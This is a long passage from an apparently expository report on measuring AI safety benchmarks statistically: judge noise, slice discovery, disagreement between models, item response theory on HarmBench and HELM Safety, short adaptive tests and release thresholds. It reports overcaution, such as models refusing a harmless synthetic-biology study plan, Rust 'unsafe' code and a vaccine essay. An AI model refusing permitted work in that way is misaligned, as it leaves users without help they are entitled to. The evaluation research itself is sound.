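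Some changes came from the judge. Larsen found that even when a model produced exactly the same text five times at temperature 0, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Over all temperatures, it gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. Even the lower figure implies at least two stray labels per 1,000 responses, so the rate of one false alarm per 1,000 in the earlier calculation is plausible. However, this judge ran at a high temperature, while the judge in the AIR-Bench study ran at 0 and should be more consistent.

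Larsen recommends at least three runs per request to find a model's usual response. For Llama, the label from one run matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The match rate rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. But if a model refuses a request 18 times in 20 and complies twice, the majority label is still a refusal. With that 10% failure rate, three runs would all be refusals 73% of the time, so a team looking for rare failures needs many more runs.

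### Grouping prompts that nobody has labeled

Once testers have a list of failures, they can look for what the failing prompts have in common. In machine learning, a group of inputs on which a model does unusually badly is called an error slice, and the search for such groups is slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task with two conditions. The average error in the group must exceed the overall average by some margin $\epsilon$, and the group must be coherent enough for a person to interpret. For safety tests, with $S$ as the group, the first condition becomes

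$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{prompt in } S) > P(\text{failure}) + \epsilon$$

Without the second condition the task would be trivial, since anyone could put all the failing prompts in one group.

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), most early methods looked for clusters of errors among image embeddings, and only a few were applied to text. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that cluster the failures and then describe each cluster from methods that describe every input and then group by description. It cites several studies in which clustering first often produced groups with no clear common feature. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds that some groups reflect noise rather than a systematic weakness, and ranks groups by how alike their members and their errors are. That ranking helps decide which groups to examine first, but in a small group, unrelated errors can also look alike by chance.

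People can help group errors with moderate effort. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software chose which errors to show a person, who judged whether they belonged to the same group. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had defined those groups beforehand, so the experiment tested how few labels the method needs to recover a known group, not whether it can find new ones.

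*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organizes the prompts in a language model benchmark into a tree that runs from broad topics to narrow ones. A language model first writes a short description of the ability that each prompt tests, and software turns the descriptions into embeddings. A clustering algorithm then divides the prompts into groups with similar descriptions and keeps dividing those groups until each branch holds a single prompt. Finally, the language model names each group by summarizing the groups below it.

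EvalTree next tests every sufficiently large group, from the top down, for performance significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all of its larger subgroups also fall below the threshold. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well in the basic arithmetic subgroup, it goes further down the tree and may report only abstract algebra. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that need trigonometry.

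Zeng and colleagues also planted ten weaknesses in artificial results and measured how well different methods recovered them. EvalTree did better than two alternatives in most comparisons. Planted weaknesses test completeness more fairly than real ones, because nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses. But the experiments covered mathematics, programming and general chat, so they don't show how well EvalTree would find rare safety failures.

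The same approach could work for safety tests, with failures in place of wrong answers. But a group of prompts that one model handles badly may be hard for every model, as privacy and impersonation were in the Aymara matrix. To find interactions, testers should first subtract the other models' average failure rate on each prompt from the tested model's rate, then search for groups of prompts where the remainder is high.

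Grouping prompts by meaning can also miss failures that depend on a prompt's form. If a model fails whenever a request is in Chinese, or is very short, those failures will be scattered across every topic in the tree. Testers would need to group the prompts again by language, length and format.

A discovered group may also reveal a fault in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues built a tree of prompt groups from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and ranked 64 models within each group. In a group about sensitive communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many prompts in the group asked for toxic content, and the stronger models ranked lower because they refused, while voters tended to prefer models that supplied it.

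### Disagreement as a search signal

Comparing several models prompt by prompt can reveal interactions without any grouping. In the four-part sum from the beginning, the prompt effect is the same for every model, so it cancels out of the spread between models and leaves only the model effects and the interactions:

$$\text{SD}_i\,(p_{ij}) = \text{SD}_i\,\big(\alpha_i + (\alpha\beta)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\text{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation over models $i$ on one prompt $j$. If there were no interactions, the spread would be equally large on every prompt. Prompts on which the models disagree much more than usual therefore point to interactions, apart from chance and judge errors. (Failure rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for disagreement, so easy and impossible prompts will always show less of it.)

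*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used this signal on a very large scale. (This Zhang led none of the other studies described here.) The researchers looked for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They took about 3,300 values, such as business effectiveness or moral instruction, and had language models write requests that set two of them against each other. Filtering left more than 410,000 requests, including a diverse subset of 300,000.

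Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values. For each request, the standard deviation of the twelve scores was calculated separately for each value, and the larger of the two was the measure of disagreement. A standard deviation of 1.5 counted as high. At that level, at least two models must differ by 3 points or more, because the standard deviation can't exceed half the range. More than 70,000 requests produced wide disagreement among most of the models.

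The researchers then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published specification. Three judges from different companies voted on each response, which was flagged if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table covers 1,000 requests, and the middle row was calculated from the published figures.

| Models flagged | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the 5 OpenAI models |
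|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some but not all | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last row. If five models respond differently and the judges flag every response, the specification may be contradictory. The judges flagged all five OpenAI models on 9.7% of requests where disagreement between the models was high, and on 0.7% where it was low.

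The middle row matters more for finding interactions. On about three quarters of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed, some models broke the specification and others didn't. Some of those splits must come from chance, because the calculation uses only one response per model, and some come from the judges, who agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42). Among the judges, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But choosing prompts by disagreement more than tripled the number of split verdicts, so it is an efficient way to pick prompts for repeated runs.

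Disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. The models disagreed on a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which Claude 4 Opus blocked. They also disagreed on a request for code using "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. Larger models refused that request, while smaller ones helped. A person has to read the responses before counting them as safety failures.

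This search also can't find failures that all the models share, because it relies on disagreement between them. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers considered a breach of the specification. In the seven-model corpus of Mishra and colleagues, the 18 prompts on which every model failed would have had a disagreement score of zero. The search also covered few serious biological and chemical risks, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write about dangerous subjects.

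### Confirming what a search finds

One harmful response that a person has read and confirmed proves that a prompt can produce the failure, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. One failure in 150 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%, and a more precise estimate requires more runs of the same prompt.

A claim about a group of prompts, like one about a suspect cell, needs to be checked on new prompts because a high failure rate can arise by luck. If a model fails on 5% of prompts of every kind and a method tests 200 groups of 30 prompts each, about three groups will show a failure rate of at least 17% by luck alone. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't correct for multiple comparisons, and they leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

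Methods that cluster only the failures are even more prone to this error. If the same model fails at random on 50 of 1,000 prompts, the algorithm can still sort those 50 into five groups of ten, and every group will have a failure rate of 100%. The rate becomes meaningful only after testers describe the group in words and also count the prompts that fit the description but didn't cause a failure.

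Zeng and colleagues checked their groups on prompts they had set aside before the search. They assigned each prompt to the nearest group in the tree, and performance in the groups identified as weak was generally below the threshold again. They got similar results with prompts from a different benchmark, which is a harder test because prompts from a single source may share accidental features.

Testers can do the same for a suspected safety weakness. They write down a description of the group of prompts, have someone who hasn't seen the failing prompts write new ones that fit it, and decide in advance what would count as confirmation. Suppose they use 100 new prompts and require at least ten failures. A group with an ordinary 5% failure rate would meet that requirement by chance about 3% of the time. A group with a true rate of 17% would meet it about 98% of the time, but one with a true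 rate of 10% would meet it only about 55% of the time and would need a larger test. As with a suspect cell, testers should also run the same 100 prompts on the other models.

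## Can item-level statistics show what a total score conceals?

The searches described so far mostly start from one model's failures, but for an established benchmark, researchers may already have results from a hundred or more models on the same prompts. Exam boards have long analysed results like these, because two students with the same mark may have got different questions right. Their main tool is the item response model, which the study of ten languages also used. An item is a single question, or here a prompt, and a pass is a safe response.

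### One trait per model

The simplest item response model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each language model one number, its trait $\theta$, and each item one number, its difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A language model with a trait of 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Software estimates all the traits and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

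The two-parameter version adds a discrimination $a$ for each item, the same measure of sharpness as in the study of ten languages:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Suppose an item has difficulty 0.5 and two models have traits of 0 and 1. If the item's discrimination is 0.5, the models pass it 44% and 56% of the time. If its discrimination is 4, they pass it 12% and 88% of the time.

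A three-parameter version also gives each item a floor, a pass rate that even the weakest model reaches. In an exam the floor comes from guessing, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a lenient judge could have the same effect in a safety test.

One trait may not be enough, since a model might be good at refusing direct requests and bad at refusing the same requests inside a story. With $d$ traits, the formula becomes

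$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\right)$$

Researchers can let every item depend on every trait, or decide in advance which trait each item belongs to.

### What one trait rules out

In log-odds, Rasch's formula is a model effect plus a prompt effect, with no interaction. The two-parameter formula allows one kind of interaction, which is

$$(a_j - \bar{a})(\theta_i - \bar{\theta})$$

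where the bars mark averages. The gap between safe and unsafe models can be wider on some items than on others, but it can't change direction. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out that a model with a higher trait must have a higher predicted chance of success on every item.

Item-level statistics can still miss a single weakness. In the four-by-five grid from the beginning, where only model C fails on fraud, the two-parameter formula fits almost perfectly. It gives fraud items a high discrimination, all other items a discrimination near zero, and model C a low trait value. The trait then measures safety on fraud, even if the researchers call it something else.

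Now suppose model D also fails half the time on hate speech. To fit the fraud results, C needs a lower trait value than D, but to fit the hate speech results, it needs a higher one. A single trait value for each model can't fit both, so some predictions must be wrong. A model-by-prompt interaction shows up in these errors, which are called misfit.

One unexpected failure is weak evidence of misfit, since a model with a 98% chance of passing will still fail sometimes. Researchers can combine the evidence over all of a model's responses with a person-fit statistic (the "person" in an exam being the student). A common one starts from the log-probability of the whole response pattern,

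$$\ell = \sum_j \big[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\big], \qquad \ell_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{\text{SD}(\ell)}$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A very negative $\ell_z$ means that the model failed items it should have passed, or passed items it should have failed, more often than expected.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench requests by deliberately creating model-by-prompt interactions. Their system prompts told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied only to a model's weakest harm category, $\ell_z$ flagged 28 of 31 runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction applied to every request, $\ell_z$ flagged only 11 of 31, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher trait level.

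This is good evidence that person-fit can detect a broad interaction, at least when a system prompt creates it. But a flag doesn't show which prompts are responsible. The researchers also counted every flag on an ordinary model as a false alarm, but some of those models may have had real weaknesses on particular requests.

### HELM Safety's average

The best-documented use of these methods on a safety score is on HELM Safety. The suite's headline score is the unweighted mean of the scores on five benchmarks, which Stanford CRFM's launch post, *HELM Safety* (2024), lists as BBQ, HarmBench, XSTest, AnthropicRedTeam and SimpleSafetyTests.

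The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models as of November 2025. The last column below is calculated from those scores.

| Model | Headline score | HarmBench | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
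| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 14.4 points on the unrounded mean, and HarmBench accounts for 11.6 of those points. Grok-4 failed HarmBench 60% of the time, but these models score nearly the same on the other four benchmarks.

HELM's version of HarmBench is also milder than the original. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each request directly, while the original benchmark applies 16 kinds of attack to the requests and uses a different judge. A high score on HELM's version is therefore weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

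### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

HarmBench largely decides the headline score, so it matters whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. In an October 2026 audit, Stewart and colleagues examined this using the results of 81 models on 398 items. They left out the three related HELM datasets that nearly every model passes.

Two language models had judged each response on a five-point scale, and the audit counted a pass only if both gave the best mark. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. Its items include 199 direct requests ("standard"), 99 requests with a longer background text ("contextual") and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

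Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each item response model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. Their measure of error was the log-loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[x\ln P + (1-x)\ln(1-P)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden responses. Lower is better, and $e^{-L}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to what actually happened. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63, or a mean probability of 53%.

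| Item response model | Log-loss | Mean probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two unnamed traits | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one per harm category | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 is probably the result of a poor fit, which would exaggerate the drop to 0.258. The two-parameter formula includes Rasch's as a special case, so it should match the training data at least as well. But the published fit statistics imply a much worse match, with a deviance (twice the negative log-likelihood) of about 24,050, compared with 16,200 for Rasch's.

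Stewart and colleagues directly compare three traits with the best one-trait result, 0.322. Three traits predicted better in all five splits, and also when both versions used Rasch's simpler formula (0.263, against 0.330 for one trait). One trait is therefore too few for these models, though the improvement is moderate. The audit doesn't establish how many traits there are, since three and seven predict about equally well.

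Much of the improvement seems to come from the copyright items. The standard and contextual traits correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When the researchers removed the copyright items, adding a second trait still helped in every split, but it lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

Their explanation is that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. The separate trait could also partly reflect how judges treat close paraphrases. When Zhang tested twelve versions of a judge's instructions, most of the disagreement also concerned copyright.

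When a test measures several traits, how models compare depends on the type of prompt, which is a form of model-by-prompt interaction. A model's results on direct requests predict its results on contextual requests fairly well, but they predict its results on copyright requests poorly.

### Comparing developers on the same item

Item response models can also show whether particular prompts are harder for one developer's models than for another's. Because one developer's models may be safer in general, researchers compare models with the same estimated level of safety rather than comparing raw pass rates. If two groups matched in this way still pass an item at different rates, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), an interaction between group and item.

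Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. For each item they sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, which combines the comparisons within the bands. A hypothetical item might have these results:

| Ability band | OpenAI: pass, fail | Anthropic: pass, fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4, 3 | 1, 2 | 10 |
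| Middle | 5, 2 | 2, 2 | 11 |
| High | 6, 1 | 3, 1 | 11 |

In each band, multiply OpenAI's passes by Anthropic's failures and divide by the total, then do the same with OpenAI's failures and Anthropic's passes. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{4\cdot2/10 + 5\cdot2/11 + 6\cdot1/11}{3\cdot1/10 + 2\cdot2/11 + 1\cdot3/11} \approx 2.4$$

So at the same ability, an OpenAI model's odds of passing this item are 2.4 times as high. With only 32 models, chance could easily produce a ratio like that. To set a threshold, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables with no DIF and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged an item in the real data only if it was more extreme than 95% of those simulated extremes.

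When the researchers matched all the models on one overall trait, the first method flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched models on the narrower trait for each kind of request, it flagged only one, a contextual item. The same change reduced the flags from 17 to 2 under a second method, based on logistic regression. Matching on the seven harm categories left two flags under the first method and five under the second, mostly on cybercrime.

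### Two readings of the vanishing flags

The flags may have come from mixing different behaviours in one score. Suppose developer X's models pass 90% of direct requests and 70% of copyright requests, while developer Y's pass 70% and 90%. If the two kinds are equally common, both developers average 80%, so matching on the total pairs their models. Direct requests then look biased toward X, and copyright requests toward Y. Matching models separately on each kind of request removes this apparent bias, because no item behaves differently from others of its kind.

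The other explanation is that narrower matching removes a real difference between the developers. Researchers estimate a model's copyright trait from the same copyright items they then test for DIF. If Anthropic's models were weaker on copyright as a whole, they would get lower trait estimates, and the comparison would pair them with equally weak OpenAI models. Stewart and colleagues say their results can't exclude such differences.

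The two readings are compatible. In the example, no item is unusual within its kind, yet anyone choosing between X and Y for work with copyrighted text still faces a 20-point gap. The second reading matters more for finding concentrated failures, and one can check it by comparing the developers' average traits for each kind of request.

The strict threshold also makes the disappearance look more complete than it was. The researchers report a looser count that applies a 5% threshold to each item separately, which should flag about 20 of 398 items by chance. It flagged 94 when models were matched on the overall trait and 50 when they were matched by kind of request. Fifty is still well above 20, so some differences within each kind probably remain. Part of the excess may arise because the simulations treated the models as independent, even though some share a developer and much of their training.

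*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a way to make the matching less circular by choosing the ability adjustment and the comparison items without using the models under test. It also warns that a large difference between model families on an item does not prove that the item is unfair or that the family caused the difference.

The groups can be languages instead of developers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on two ability benchmarks, 48.3% of translated mathematics questions and 31.8% of translated general-knowledge questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. This is an interaction between question and language, but it doesn't show that some language models are more affected than others.

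### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published an analysis similar to the HarmBench one but covering eight benchmarks. They collected one response per prompt from up to 192 language models at temperature 0, then fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark to estimate each language model's ability on it. For the 134 language models with complete scores, they looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities.

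One factor explained 47% of the variance between models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), so knowing how strictly a model refuses is practically no help in predicting whether it repeats common misconceptions.

The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the second, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. The factors also coincide with how the benchmarks were scored.

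| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

AdvBench shares a factor with a test of health questions, although one would expect AdvBench, with its plainly harmful instructions, to group with HarmBench. AdvBench and the health test are the only benchmarks scored by searching for phrases, so some of the apparent third safety trait may be a habit of wording refusals in a certain way. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with a language model as judge would test this.

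Even three factors leave out a lot. In 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of models, the two models had abilities too similar for a 40-item test to distinguish on any benchmark. The models in these pairs still got different verdicts on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 items.

Some of these disagreements are noise. When the researchers collected responses from the same model again, the verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, repetition alone would produce about 320 disagreements. That would leave about 700 items on which models with matching abilities seem to behave differently.

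### Tests with ten items

Item response models also let testers shorten a benchmark. The usefulness of an item for measuring a trait is its Fisher information, which for the two-parameter formula is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1.0 unit of information if the model passes it half the time, but only 0.08 if the model passes it 98% of the time. An adaptive test starts by assuming that the model's trait level is average, then repeatedly gives the model the most informative item for the current estimate and updates that estimate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) developed this approach for tests of ability.

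Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which cuts the cost by 97% to 99%. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks.

Ten randomly selected items save as much as ten adaptively selected ones, so the benefit of adaptive selection is any gain in accuracy. With ten items, the adaptive test's error was 18% to 34% lower than that of random selection. With 25 items, it was 4% to 21% lower, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

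*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports similar results for six benchmarks, four of them using HELM data. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 ranked models in an order that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random selection was slightly better than adaptive selection at 17 items (0.92 against 0.90). Each correlation is an average over many random test groups of only ten models each.

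### What a short test leaves out

A test can estimate the total score accurately and still miss a concentrated failure. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and one generally safe model fails 20 that every other model passes. Those failures lower its score by 2 percentage points. Ten randomly chosen prompts would include at least one of the 20 about 18% of the time, and an adaptive test would almost never include one.

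The adaptive test skips these prompts because the formula assigns them almost no information. A curve that must rise with the trait can't represent an item that only a safe model fails, so the best fit is nearly flat, close to a 100% pass rate. If 191 of 192 models pass an item and its discrimination is 0.5, its information is about $0.25 \times 0.0052 = 0.0013$. An item with a discrimination of 2 and an even chance of a pass has nearly 800 times as much.

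Choosing the items on which models disagree most doesn't help much either. Spagliardi and colleagues tried this by ranking items by entropy, which is highest when half the models pass. An item that only one of 77 models fails scores a tenth of the maximum.

The usual checks on a short test would not reveal the loss either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built fixed 25-item tests for the three factors, but the typical errors on new models were between 4 and 6.5 points, too large for a 2-point drop to be noticeable. Spagliardi and colleagues judged their tests by whether the models stayed in the same order, and a failure on 20 prompts may not change that order.

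Before choosing items, both teams also removed any that gave every model the same result. Such items can't distinguish between the models already tested, but a new model could be the first to fail one.

Person-fit can't rescue a ten-item adaptive test. An item's contribution to the variance of $\ell$ is

$$P_j(1-P_j)\left[\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}\right]^2$$

which is zero when $P_j$ is one half. An adaptive test looks for items where the model is about equally likely to pass or fail, and on such items neither result is a surprise. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran their own person-fit tests on 196 items, and again on 100.

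Spagliardi and colleagues don't discuss the risk that shortening a benchmark will hide failures specific to one model. They do say that a reduced test only reproduces the full benchmark's results, and that this doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment or that the same items will stay informative for future models. They also acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model could refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

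Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend short tests for checking a model after fine-tuning or a change of system prompt. This makes the problem more serious, because either change could create a weakness on one kind of request, and a short test that reliably detects a general decline would often miss such a weakness.

Short tests are still worth using if testers don't treat them as a replacement for the full set. A developer could measure the general level of safety with ten items and use the thousands of saved calls for repeated runs and fresh prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly suggest using the saved calls to cover more benchmarks.

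### A map of models and items

Luo and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep the interactions in the analysis. They use a latent space item response model, which places language models and items on the same two-dimensional map and lowers the chance of a pass as the distance between them grows:

$$\text{log-odds of a pass} = \theta_i + \beta_j - \lVert z_i - w_j\rVert$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the item's easiness, $z_i$ is the language model's position and $w_j$ is the item's position. If $\theta_i + \beta_j$ is 2, a language model passes 82% of the time at distance 0.5 from the item and 12% of the time at distance 4. Two language models with the same $\theta$ can therefore each do better on the items nearest to them, which a single trait doesn't allow.

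The data come from benchmarks of ability, so a pass here is a correct answer. The main analysis covers 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two models, versions of Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1, got 3,253 and 3,239 questions right. Their scores differ by only 14, but on 2,158 questions one model was right and the other wrong. If their answers were unrelated, we would expect about 2,830 such questions.

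The map also helped explain some of the interactions. In a task about who is lying, the questions split into two clusters by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". One model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, and another did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the first model always answered "Yes" and the second always answered "No". Judged by their totals alone, 49% and 51%, the two models would seem equally mediocre at reasoning.

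To see how much such patterns affect a ranking, Luo and colleagues estimated each model's tendency to do better on questions with particular correct answers. Removing this tendency from the scores moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The new ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because in a separate test with 17 models, a similar adjustment made the ranking agree less with one based on the full text of the answers.

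Distances on the map still improved predictions after the researchers accounted for the task and the correct answer. In a group of 100 models, the log-loss on hidden responses fell from 0.354 to 0.332. So systematic interactions remained, although the test covered only new responses from the same models to the same questions.

The method might work less well on safety tests. When nearly every response is safe, most items give little information about a model's position on the map. Two dimensions are also too few to represent hundreds of unrelated weaknesses, so the map should be better at showing patterns that many models share than a failure unique to one model. To find such a failure, testers would still need to compare each model's results with the predictions, prompt by prompt.

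## How should results be reported and used in release decisions?

A short test can miss a concentrated failure, and even when a longer test finds one, the published summary can hide it. The uneven model from the discussion of averages fails on 2% of prompts in nineteen types and 50% in the twentieth, while the even model fails on 4.4% in every type, so both average 4.4% across types. Besides the mean, testers could report each model's failure rate on its worst type, its mean rate across the worst tenth of types, or the number of types where its rate exceeds a limit such as 10%.

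To find the worst tenth, testers start with the worst type and add the next worst until they have a tenth of all prompts. With twenty types of equal size, that means two types:

$$\frac{50\% + 2\%}{2} = 26\%$$

Regrouping the same responses affects these summaries differently. In the table, "split" means testers divide the weak type into equal halves, and the model always fails on one half and never on the other. "Merged" means they combine the weak type with one ordinary type.

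| | Even model | Uneven model | Uneven, split | Uneven, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Mean over types | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Worst type | 4.4% | 50% | 100% | 26% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 4.4% | 26% | 26.5% | 26% |
| Types above 10% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 19 |

The mean over prompts doesn't depend on how the prompts are grouped. But lowering the failure rate on the nineteen ordinary types from 2% to about 0.7% reduces the mean as much as halving the failure rate on the weak type.

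The failure rate on the worst prompt type doesn't change when a model improves on other types. It can also miss deterioration, since the uneven model's other nineteen rates could rise from 2% to 49% without changing it. It also depends heavily on how prompts are grouped. Splitting the weak type doubled the rate, and merging nearly halved it.

A count of prompt types with failure rates above 10% doesn't distinguish a rate of 11% from one of 100%, and it is zero for a model that fails on 9.9% of the prompts in every type. A developer could also reduce the uneven model's count to zero by merging the weak type with six ordinary ones, because the combined rate would be 8.9%.

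The mean of the worst tenth barely changed in either regrouping, though merging the weak type with three others would reduce it to 14%. It is also the same for one type at 50% and one at 2% as for two types at 26%. A buyer with a particular use in mind most needs to know which type is weak, and none of these summaries shows that.

### One number or a limit on every cell

A buyer who compares ten models on twenty prompt types has 200 failure rates to read, and probably no model is best on every prompt type. A single score for each model lets the buyer rank them. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, justifies its top-level grade as an aid for nontechnical people deciding whether to buy or release a system. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson of MLCommons describes the grades as something "a nonexpert can actually understand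 and reason with".

An overall average is also less noisy. With 50 prompts of each type, the standard error of the uneven model's mean is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 7 points for its score on the weak type alone.

In a composite score, good results in one area can offset bad results in another. If copyright and weapons have equal weight, a developer who cuts copyright failures by five points can let weapons failures rise by five points without changing the score, an exchange few people would accept. One component can also largely determine the score, as HarmBench does in HELM Safety. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for reporting capability, behavior under attack and public disclosure separately rather than as one safety score.

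A limit on every cell rules out such exchanges. It also lets a company set different limits for different harms, for example a failure rate of 10% on copyright requests but only 0.5% on requests about weapons.

### When a limit punishes more testing

The main objection to cell limits is that they penalize companies for testing more types of prompts. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% on every type, the limit is 10% and each type has 50 prompts. Each type then has a 3.8% chance of exceeding the limit. The model has a 54% chance of exceeding it on at least one type if there are 20 types, and a 98% chance if there are 100. The company could reduce this risk by testing fewer types or merging them, so the rule would discourage the tests that find concentrated failures.

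Applying the limit to an interval instead of the observed rate helps, but the result depends on which end of the interval is used. If a cell breaks the rule only when the lower end is above 10%, small cells can pass despite high failure rates. With ten prompts, a model would need to fail on four before the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval rose above 10%.

If the company must instead show that the upper end is below 10%, small cells make it harder to pass. With 50 prompts per cell, the model could fail at most once in each. Even a model with a true failure rate of 2% in every cell would almost never pass in all 20. With 200 prompts per cell, it could fail up to 12 times in each, and the same model would pass in all 20 more than 99% of the time.

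A two-stage rule needs fewer prompts. The company tests every type with 50 prompts and retests any type with an observed rate above 10% on 200 fresh prompts. It holds the release only if the whole interval from the second test is above 10%, which requires at least 28 failures. For the model that fails on 5% of everything, about four types in 100 would go to the second test, and there is practically no chance that any of them would fail it. The rule would catch a type with a true rate of 20% about 94% of the time, so it handles the objection well for severe weaknesses. It would usually miss a type with a true rate of 12%.

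That may be acceptable for copyright but not for biological weapons. For the most serious harms, it seems better to use large cells and require the company to show that the upper end is below the limit. Both rules still need human labels in any cell that decides the outcome, to rule out bias in the judge.

### How AILuminate turns failures into grades

AILuminate combines an overall grade with a grade for each hazard. In version 1.0, the official English test contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. A failure is a response that breaks the benchmark's written standard, as judged by several language models together. The grade depends mostly on a ratio:

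$$S^* = \frac{\text{failure rate of the tested system}}{\text{failure rate of the reference}}$$

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
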